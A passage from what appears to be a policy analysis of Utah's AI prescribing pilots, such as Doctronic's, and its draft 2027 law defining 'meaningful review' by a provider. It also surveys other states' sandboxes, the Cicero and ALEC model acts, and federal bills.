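In October the Office also signed contracts with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The announcement doesn't make them prescribing companies like Doctronic. Stevens reported that outside evaluators were part of the October launch, and the Office says academic health organizations will examine the AI's decision logs and try to make its safeguards fail. University of Utah Health would fit that description, but it isn't clear which tools each system will test or whether either will examine Doctronic's.

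Large health systems have the patient records and clinical staff that an evaluation needs. But they have a potential conflict of interest, because they could later compete with these companies or buy their products. At least three members of the Office's advisory group also work for the University of Utah or Intermountain, so the state should make sure nobody advises on a product and then evaluates it.

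The Office has asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Even at three hours each, a working group would need about 120 hours of meetings to read and discuss them, before any revisions. The Office has said third-party evaluators will also vet new proposals, which would reduce the load. Approving pilots in small batches would help more, because the state could apply what it learned from one batch to the next. Vaidya (2026) wrote in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the October pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

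### Other states and Congress

Hooper Lundy wrote that Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created their own regulatory sandboxes, and Perrone reported that Wyoming was also waiving rules for AI. A sandbox makes a pilot possible, but none of these states appears to have announced AI renewals like Utah's.

Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have gone further and proposed permanent licenses for AI that diagnoses or prescribes without human supervision. Idaho's House Bill 945 and Iowa's HSB 766 would require audits, according to PYMNTS. Perrone found that many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute.

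That template would take much of the decision away from medical boards. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice, made up of technologists and clinicians, to regulate AI services. The board would need a two-thirds vote to restrict what an AI may do or to limit entry to the market. On a board of nine, four members could block a restriction, such as taking blood thinners off the list after a run of bad renewals, even if the other five supported it. If other rules need only a simple majority, five members could loosen the limits. The Institute also offers a version without the new board.

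The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has a similar draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Under it, the board would only advise the state's licensing division, much as Utah's Medical Licensing Board does now.

At the federal level, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft bill in October 2026 under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Insurance coverage could matter as much as legal permission, since few companies will build a service that no insurer covers. Penn LDI reported that Bergman, another of its experts, has instead called on Congress to create a national Office of Clinical AI Oversight to license these systems.

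### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026, the Office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for a bill in Utah's 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would sort clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides they should. Directive systems may act before a provider reviews the case, as long as they follow a pre-approved protocol. Integrated autonomous systems can diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review" by a provider.

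A review would be meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the AI's output for that particular patient before it took effect and was free to reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or checking with too little time or information wouldn't count.

Doctronic's Phase 2 and Phase 3 would clearly fail this test. Phase 1 would probably pass, but it could fail the requirement for enough information. If a physician approved Frank's metformin without access to his kidney results, Frank's lawyer could argue that the review wasn't meaningful.

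The definition is close to what Public Citizen asked for, but Public Citizen wanted meaningful review of every renewal. The draft would let an AI operate without that review if the company had a regulatory mitigation agreement. Whoever controlled such a system would be subject to malpractice claims as a health care provider, and no agreement could waive that liability.

Because these agreements are temporary, the legislature would have to change the law again after this draft before Doctronic could permanently renew prescriptions autonomously, even if the pilot succeeds. In the meantime, a company would still need approval from the Office and the agency that regulates its field. For AI prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which the Medical Licensing Board would apparently still advise. The Office calls the draft "not set in stone" and has asked for comments,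 so the Board can still ask legislators to give it a vote.
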